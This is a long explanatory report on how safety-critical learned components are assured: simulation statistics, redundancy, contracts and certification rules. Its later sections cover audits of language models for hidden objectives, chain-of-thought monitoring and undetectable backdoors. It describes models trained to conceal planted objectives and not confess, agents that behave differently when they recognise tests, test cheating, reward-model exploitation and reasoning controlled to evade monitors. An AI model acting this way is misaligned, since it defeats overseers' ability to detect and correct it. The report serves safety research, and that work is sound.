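Suppose a child runs into the road in one scene out of 100,000, and the car hits the child in 1% of those scenes. The true collision rate is 10⁻⁷ per scene, so ordinary simulation would need a billion runs to produce about 100 collisions. If engineers put a running child into half of the scenes, 20,000 runs produce about as many. Each collision then gets a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002, and 100 collisions at that weight, divided by 20,000 runs, give the true rate of 10⁻⁷. The estimate is accurate to within about 10%.

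Another technique, splitting, simulates a rare event in stages. The simulator first finds runs in which the car comes within 20 metres of another vehicle, restarts many copies from those moments, keeps the ones that come within 10 metres, and repeats this with shorter distances until some runs end in a collision. If one run in ten passes each of six stages, the collision rate is 10⁻⁶, and a few thousand runs are enough to estimate it.

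Both techniques assume that engineers know what leads to failures. In the example with the child, suppose the detector has an unknown fault that causes a collision in one ordinary scene per million. The 10,000 ordinary scenes in the simulation have only a 1% chance of revealing the fault. Engineers would report a rate of 10⁻⁷ when the true rate is 11 times as high. Splitting has trouble with sudden failures, because a detector that misses a pedestrian without warning produces no sequence of near misses to follow.

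The probabilities in the simulator have to be right too. If children run into the road twice as often as engineers believe, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. That error may be tolerable, but a simulator in which all children look alike could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anyone noticing. Rare-event simulation greatly reduces the number of runs needed, but its result depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

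### Two channels that fail together

Redundancy is the traditional way to reach very low failure rates. If two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands, and the system fails only when both do, its failure rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per demand, provided the channels fail independently. Engineers can establish each channel's rate with about 30,000 demands without a failure, whereas establishing the system's rate by testing both channels together would take about 300 million.

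A common cause destroys most of this benefit. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from something that affects both, such as fog or a shared power supply, the rate becomes

0.1 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁵

This rate is a thousand times higher than 10⁻⁸, and almost all of it comes from the shared failures. A third channel barely helps if the same cause affects it too. To get close to 10⁻⁸, engineers would have to ensure that only about one in 10,000 failures is shared. A test of 30,000 demands would probably miss the problem, because it has a 74% chance of producing no joint failures.

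Channels can fail together even if separate teams build them and nothing physical connects them, because some inputs are harder than others. Let d(x) be the probability that a network trained in a certain way fails on input x. Two networks trained separately in that way both fail on x with probability d(x)², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The calculation that assumes independence includes only the first term. Suppose 1% of images show a dark road in rain, and each network fails on 1% of those and on no other images. Each network's failure rate is then 10⁻⁴. Their joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times the 10⁻⁸ obtained by assuming independence, even though neither network influences the other.

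Networks trained on similar data probably have more in common than this. If the training photographs contain no overturned lorries, every network trained on them must extrapolate to recognise one. If annotators overlooked distant pedestrians in the dark, every network learns to ignore them. Two suppliers may also adapt the same publicly available network to their own data, so both products inherit its weaknesses. Retraining with different random starting weights doesn't remove any of these shared problems.

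Engineers can measure some of this overlap on reference data. If two detectors each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and their misses are independent, about one pedestrian should be missed by both. If both miss the same 40, the second detector adds much less than it would if the misses were independent. But this test measures overlap among common failures, and the rare failures that decide whether a system reaches a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ may overlap more or less than the common ones.

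### Combining evidence through contracts

Assume-guarantee contracts let engineers combine evidence about components without assuming that the components fail independently. A component's contract states what must be true of its inputs and surroundings (the assumption) and what the component then delivers (the guarantee). For example, a braking controller's contract might assume that the measured distance is accurate to within a metre and guarantee full braking whenever the car is too close. If the distance sensor's contract guarantees that accuracy, it meets the controller's assumption. When engineers retrain one component, they only have to recheck its contract.

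Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that attaches probabilities to contracts. Each contract can rest on simulated tests, on a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean, or on an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, the tool concludes that both hold with probability at least

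p₁ + p₂ − 1

For contracts that hold with probabilities of 99.9% and 99%, this gives 98.9%. The rule adds the failure probabilities, so it remains valid even if the two components always fail together. But it multiplies the confidence levels, which requires the evidence for the two contracts to be independent. Two test campaigns that share a flawed simulator would break this condition.

In their first case study, a car used the median of three distance readings to keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. The readings came from a radar, whose manufacturer guaranteed its accuracy if the car ahead was wide enough, a laser sensor with a guarantee for weather without rain or snow, and a learned camera system with no guarantee. Vin and colleagues proved that the median is accurate whenever at least two of the readings are. For example, if the true distance is 40 metres and the sensors report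 39.5, 40.6 and 90, the median is 40.6. The proof and the two guarantees covered 35% of the scenes, and the tool did all its testing on the other 65%.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool established with 99.8% confidence that the car kept its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Without the sensor guarantees, the same amount of simulation gave a lower bound of 91.55%. Longer tests could not have raised either figure above 99%, because the researchers had assumed that full braking works as specified only 99% of the time.

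The second study simulated a drone that flies along a wall in wind. The sensors' rated conditions covered 53% of the scenes. Eight hours of simulation gave a bound of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing the drone as a whole, both at 99.9% confidence. These bounds seem to follow the rule for failure-free trials, which becomes 6.9/n at this confidence level. If no simulated flight failed, they correspond to about 3,600 and 1,800 flights, so removing about half of the scenes from the test roughly doubled the effective number of flights.

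The gain in the braking study is harder to explain. Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes of testing with the sensor guarantees gave a stronger result than eight hours without them. That is a 32-fold difference in time, but skipping 35% of the scenes should make testing only about 1.5 times as efficient. The simulated sensors may sometimes have broken their guarantees, so that ordinary testing counted failures that the assumptions had excluded from the other analysis.

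Vin and colleagues describe both studies as simplified, and the results apply only to the simulated systems. The simulation modeled the "learned" camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance rather than by running a network, so it couldn't reproduce the shared or systematic failures that real detectors have.

A failure bound of 0.19% per flight is also very far from 10⁻⁹. But the method shows what it would take to get there. If proofs cover everything except a share s of scenes, and m tests in the remaining scenes all succeed, the failure probability is at most about

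s × 3/m

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per scene takes 1.4 billion tests if s, the share of scenes the proofs don't cover, is 47%, but only 3,000 if s is one in a million. Proofs that cover nearly everything can therefore greatly reduce testing, but engineers would first have to show that s is that small, which takes about 3 million representative scenes, and that the assumptions behind the proofs fail in fewer than one in a billion scenes.

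### Confidence in the assumptions

Those assumptions can fail during operation, but a system that detects the failure in time can hand over to a fallback. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, studied networks proven to steer a vehicle safely when two conditions hold. Roughly, the vehicle must be in a state that the proof covers, and its sensors and motion must behave as the model predicts. For each condition, a monitor estimates the probability that it currently holds. The researchers calibrated each monitor separately and multiplied the resulting probabilities. If the estimates are 95% and 90%, the combined confidence that the proof applies is 85.5%.

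The experiments used a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The table shows the average gap between the stated confidences and the observed frequency of safe runs.

| Monitor | Calibration error, hill-climbing car | Calibration error, underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
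| Product of both | 0.129 | 0.107 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped in the car's case. For the underwater vehicle, the product of their outputs was not measurably better calibrated than the first monitor alone, because results varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between repeated runs.

An average error treats false alarms and missed alarms alike, so Ruchkin and colleagues also measured the largest amount by which a monitor overstated safety in any range of confidence. For the product, this was 0.18 in both studies. Squaring the product, which turns 85.5% into 73%, removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but more than doubled the average calibration error. For the car, squaring barely changed the overstatement.

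Multiplying the two confidences assumes that the conditions fail independently, and Ruchkin and colleagues warn about conditions that share a cause of failure. If the proof needs both conditions to hold, a shared cause makes the product too cautious, because the failures overlap. If it needs only one, as with redundant sensors, a shared cause makes the combined confidence too high. For example, if two sensors each work 99% of the time, at least one works 99.99% of the time when they fail independently, but only 99% when they always fail together.

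Calibration errors of around 0.1 are too large for these monitors to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. The monitors could help determine when a system should stop relying on its proof, which is a less demanding task.

### What certifiers ask for

Aviation authorities dealt with the sceptics' argument long ago by not requiring anyone to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ for software. That figure applies to the failure of an aircraft function, and DO-178C, the airborne software standard, assigns no failure rate to the code that implements the function. The standard sorts software into levels by the severity of a failure, which could be catastrophic at level A and would be major at level C, and requires more tracing, review and testing at the higher levels.

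Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, so a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a replacement for the parts of this approach that don't fit learned components. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the draft, limits the first issue to level C and below, and to networks trained in advance on labelled examples, with no learning in operation. The committee explains the level C limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Statistical evidence is also still practical at that level, because 300,000 failure-free hours can support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a fleet of 100 aircraft could collect them in about a year of heavy use.

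The ED-324 draft treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error, a considerable change from DO-178C's line-by-line tracing. After its first ballot, the committee had about 1,800 comments to work through and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that month, still lists ED-324 as under development. The working group's page gives a target date of June 2027 for a follow-up report on reinforcement learning (EUROCAE).

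The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025. They set general requirements for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency also released a draft of its latest concept paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent (EASA, 2026).

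In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) outlines the evidence it expects. Developers must define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, test how well the model generalises and handles disturbances, and link this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment. They must also plan how to detect falling performance and changes in the data after deployment. The effort they put into this should grow with the risk and with how much people rely on the system. The paper sets no separate failure rate for learned components, and EASA insists that AI cannot lower the level of safety expected in aviation.

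For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a safety argument that covers data, training and monitoring after release. It supplements the existing standards for faults in vehicle electronics and for hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a pedestrian. It is a "publicly available specification", which has a lower status than a full international standard. It leaves developers to decide how much evidence is enough for their component.

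The EU's AI Act will add legal duties for high-risk systems. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The act applies to aviation indirectly, through EASA's own rules, and the November 2025 proposal is part of EASA's response.

### Approvals so far

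No regulator appears to have approved a learned component for a flight-critical function, meaning one whose failure could by itself endanger the aircraft. EASA's September 2026 paper describes AI assistance for aircrew as something that industry is exploring. EASA's 2023 roadmap mentions certification projects that already apply the agency's guidance, through special conditions agreed for each product. However, it describes the systems involved as support for pilots and air traffic controllers (EASA). The satellite and the F-16 flown by learned controllers were experiments.

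This conclusion rests partly on the absence of any announcement, and a regulator could have approved a component without publicity. But other sources support it. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, says AI in airliners has not yet moved beyond decision support. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, says it is still unclear how to certify such components with confidence. Neogi (2025), in the NASA presentation *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, attributes high development costs and slow adoption to the lack of suitable assurance methods.

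The draft standard wouldn't change this directly, because the most dangerous functions need software above level C. A manufacturer that wants to use a learned component for one of these functions would presumably still have to negotiate special conditions with the regulator, or pair the component with a monitor and fallback that can meet the higher level.

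## Can inspecting a component's internals reveal its objective?

A failure rate measured in tests is a reliable guide to failures in use only if the component behaves the same way in both. A language-model agent that recognises tests may behave differently in use, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference. Some researchers therefore want to look for the agent's objective in its weights and activations, the numbers that its units compute while it processes an input.

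Proponents of inspection have a good argument that a component's internals contain information about its objective. If two agents would act differently in some untested situation, they compute different functions, so their weights must differ even if their test records are identical. Sceptics doubt that anyone can interpret this difference. They also point out that an engineer who gets an answer from an inspection tool has no way to tell how often such answers are right.

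### An objective planted on purpose

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to get high scores from a reward model, even where those scores were mistaken. A reward model is a second network that developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues then trained the language model to conceal this objective, and had four teams who did not know the objective try to find it. Three of the teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

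*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) names sparse autoencoders as one of the methods that worked. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, many of which a person can label, such as "criticism of government". The teams inferred the objective from which features were active.

This success doesn't show that access to internals was necessary, because Marks and colleagues also used techniques that need only the model's text. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information that training has suppressed in its replies.

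### Success rates by method

A game with human players can't be repeated once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the players with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They started from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained every copy not to confess.

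The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent did 16 runs with each tool on each model. The table gives the overall success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report for six set-ups.

| Extra tool | What it works on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | text | 35.5% |
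| The model continues raw text, with no chat format | text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | text | 53.2% |
| The agent writes the start of the model's reply | text | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | text | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make replies more honest | internals | 22.3% |

The three best methods all used a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat.

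Tools that use internals helped only on some models. On the 14 that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. They could still make a large difference on individual models. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. An activation oracle, which answers questions about activations in plain language, raised the count to 14, but two of the text-only methods reached 15.

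These rates depend on the agent as well as the tools. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input format of programming contests. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed up on the clue.

The rates also don't measure false alarms. Every model in the collection had a planted behaviour, and the agent was told to find it, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. An engineer deciding whether to approve a component needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

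### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went back to the model that Marks and colleagues had made. Their tool consists of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a written description z, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

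‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

so the description has to carry the information that was in the activation. In the finished tools, the squared error was 20% to 40% of what the second model would get by always guessing the average activation.

Agents with this tool were better at finding the root cause of the planted misbehaviour than agents without it, and could do so without seeing the data used to plant the misbehaviour.

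However, the formula rewards any text that helps the second model rebuild the numbers, whether or not the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some descriptions made plainly false claims about the conversation. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme was usually right, so the researchers look for claims that recur across neighbouring words.

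The researchers checked some descriptions by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data where the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

Anthropic most wants to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested without writing that it does, but no such check exists for this measurement. The tool reports this suspicion more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often when researchers make the tests more realistic. These differences are in the expected direction, but they don't establish that the reported rate is correct.

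### How the planting affects the result

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism. Szablewski and colleagues suspected that the standard methods for creating model organisms leave unusually clear traces. They planted three harmless quirks in small models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often.

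In most cases, the inspection tools did much better on some of the seven versions than on others. They should have done about equally well on all of them if they measured only the quirk. No training method consistently made the quirk easiest to find. Quirks mixed into the model's original training were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards. When a second model learned the quirk by imitating the first one's answers, the tools generally did far worse. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

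Ordinary training resembles the mixed-in version more than the added-on one, so success rates on the usual model organisms are probably higher than they would be on ordinarily trained models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measures of how realistic a planted behaviour is and finds that they correlate with how easily auditors detect it. The paper also warns that developers could optimise for these measures without making the models more realistic.

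### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of inspection tools on natural behaviour. The researchers had an AI system search tens of thousands of prompts for surprising behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short program that picks a random whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. The result lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the names had caused it.

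The effect of each edit is known, so it can be used to check an agent's predictions. The agent reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 or less. They compared agents that saw only the conversation with agents that could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

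None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three developers, even after another AI model spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool. The finding is more credible because several of the researchers had helped develop the tools.

The proposed explanation is that planted behaviours leave recognisable traces. A model trained to keep a secret word represents that word even in conversations that never mention it, so an auditor only has to look for content unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the conversation itself. The tools' output included both the cause and the behaviour, but so did the conversation, and the output rarely connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated a cause and its effect in only 0.6% of cases.

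Supporters often say these tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples, including the Russian answers, and found that a language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

The test covers only causes that someone can find by editing a prompt, but the tools are meant for cases where nobody can. It also excludes methods that change activations, because changing them comes close to running the experiment whose result the agent has to predict. All three tools have helped auditors uncover planted behaviours, so a tool that fails this test might still detect an objective that arose by itself, though it is unclear whether any of them would.

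### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitoring programs to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. Reading it is much easier than interpreting activations.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that monitorability, the extent to which a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour, is lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also control the content of its reasoning better than Sol.

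OpenAI adds that its findings about evasion come largely from tests where researchers told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do but not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It still concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the model's written reasoning.

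A change in design could remove the written reasoning altogether. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for this kind of monitoring, including that models must need written reasoning for complex tasks. Press reports say Astra uses a looped design, which passes activations through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before each written word. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until people can't read any of the reasoning.

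Even readable reasoning may not accurately describe what the model computes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three open models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* and found that internals can provide evidence when the text does not, and vice versa. When the models looked for security flaws in code, the researchers found internal representations that influenced the answers, but a monitor that read the reasoning did no better than always giving the most common verdict. When the models answered factual questions after a hint from a supposed authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism.

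Written reasoning also tends to describe the next step, and one step can serve several objectives. Of the two agents that manage a company's servers, one aims to keep them working and the other aims to keep the number of reported faults low. Both could truthfully write "restart the failed server so that the fault clears". A monitor would learn that the agent is trying to clear the fault, but not which of the two objectives it has.

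### What would count as reference data

Engineers can measure an obstacle detector's error rate because people can label the pedestrians in a photograph, but nobody can label a model's objective that way. Researchers know a model's objective with confidence only if they planted it, and planted objectives seem to be easier to read than natural ones. An inspection tool may therefore do very well on models with planted objectives, called model organisms, while its error rate on the components engineers want to approve remains unknown.

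Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds seem insufficient on their own. The problem is partly circular, because labelling a false statement as deceptive requires knowing what the system was trying to achieve, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

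A proper reference case would be a component whose objective arose without anyone planting it and was identified without the tool under test. Some cases already exist among small agents. Nobody planted the CoinRun agent's tendency to run to the end of the level, and researchers revealed it by moving the coin. Researchers could freeze many such agents, have a tool predict from the weights and activations what each one would do in changed levels, and only then run those levels. The 108 maze agents that Brown and Young trained could serve as a ready-made collection. A tool that failed on them would be hard to trust on larger systems, but success would be only weak evidence that the tool works on language models, which differ greatly from maze agents.

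The prompt edits of Karvonen and colleagues provide reliable labels for what caused single behaviours in language models. These labels aren't enough to test whether a tool can identify an objective, because an objective should explain behaviour across many situations, including some that haven't occurred yet. Developers could also record a tool's findings on every model before release and compare them with what users and investigators later discover. This would produce realistic test cases, but slowly, and if the tool missed an objective that never caused visible harm, its "all clear" would be recorded as correct.

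The collection would also need components without harmful objectives, to measure false alarms. These may be harder to certify than the harmful ones, because good test results can't rule out a harmful objective.

The test set would also have to be large. If a tool finds the objective in all of 59 independent cases, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of similar ones. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 different behaviours. At the same confidence level, a tool that found all 14 could still miss up to 19% of new behaviours, even if they came from the same source. Objectives that arise in future models won't come from that source, so the calculation's assumption of exchangeability doesn't hold.

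### Compact proofs

Turning an understanding of a network's internals into a proven bound is attractive because a proof needs no reference data. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for very small transformers, the same general type of network as language models. Each one reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to return the largest. It has a single layer and represents each number as a list of 32 values.

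The researchers first worked out how the networks do this. A transformer gives each item in its input a share of its attention, and in these networks the attention to a number is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number rises by one. The network then copies whatever it attends to. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the attention on 50 is 3.4 ÷ (3.4 + 3), or about 53%, so the network outputs 50 by a narrow margin.

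They then used this account to prove a lower limit on accuracy with far less computation than running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The table gives averages over 151 networks, whose true accuracy averages 99.92%.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's three internal paths separately | 34 million | 95.31% |
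| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use a cruder simplification of one path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the network, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. If ten parts of a network each add an error of 0.1 in a random direction, the total is typically about 0.3, but the proof must allow for a total of 1. With a thousand parts, the typical total is about 3 and the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up as a key obstacle, and it becomes more serious as networks grow.

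*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to assess explanations, since a more faithful explanation of the network gives a tighter bound. This partly avoids the shortage of reference data, because the network's own weights determine the score. But the bound is on accuracy at an exactly defined task. To use it on an agent's objective, engineers would need a formal definition of acceptable behaviour and an explanation of a network millions of times larger.

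### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A less ambitious aim than proof is to estimate how often a component would do something harmful. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests how this could help with an agent that behaves well only in tests. Engineers would define a probability distribution over inputs that gives every possible real situation at least a tiny probability, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under that distribution. If the estimate were above zero, the agent would fail, even if nobody had found the situation that triggers the output.

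The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers that predict the next word or part of a word. Wu and Hilton chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities by running each network on 4.3 billion random inputs, in which the rarest outputs would appear only about four times each. Each estimation method was allowed to run the network 65,536 times.

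One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the rare output and uses importance sampling to estimate its probability. The other group works from activations. Its best method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the rare output. This method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

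Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates, but it has to find an input that triggers the output. If the trigger works like a password, the search will probably fail and the estimate will be zero. The activation method doesn't need such an input, so Wu and Hilton are still interested in it.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to activations, approaching the rare output in stages. The networks again had one, two and four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the older activation method on two of the three networks and nearly tied it on the other. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, and a safety engineer might well prefer it for that reason.

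Nobody has shown that either approach works on a large model. The inputs in Wu and Hilton's experiments were strings of independently drawn words, and the outputs were single words. A harmful plan may take thousands of words and several actions, and engineers would need a definition of "catastrophic" that a program can apply to the whole plan.

### Hidden behaviour that no inspection can find

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that whoever trains a network can plant a hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect, in some cases even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that certain standard cryptographic problems are too hard for any practical computer. If they are, no efficient inspection tool works on every network, and a company that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust can't rely on inspection alone. The theorem concerns deliberate planting by a skilled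 adversary, so it doesn't imply that an objective that arises by accident will be equally well hidden.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) examines whether engineers can remove such behaviour without detecting it. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To compute 3 + 4, a user picks a random number, say 10, and has the program compute 3 + 10 = 13, 4 − 10 = −6, and then 13 + (−6) = 7. If someone has tampered with the answer to 3 + 4, this does no harm because the program is never given that sum. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, all three steps are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation 101 times with different random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right result about 99% of the time.

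This protection works only if the component is right on most inputs, so that its answers to randomly chosen questions are usually correct. The task must also let the user work out the answer to one question from the answers to other, randomly chosen ones. Addition allows this, and some nearly linear engineering calculations may too. Nobody knows how to work out whether one photograph shows a pedestrian from a detector's answers about random other photographs, or how to replace a language-model agent's next action with a combination of its actions in unrelated situations.
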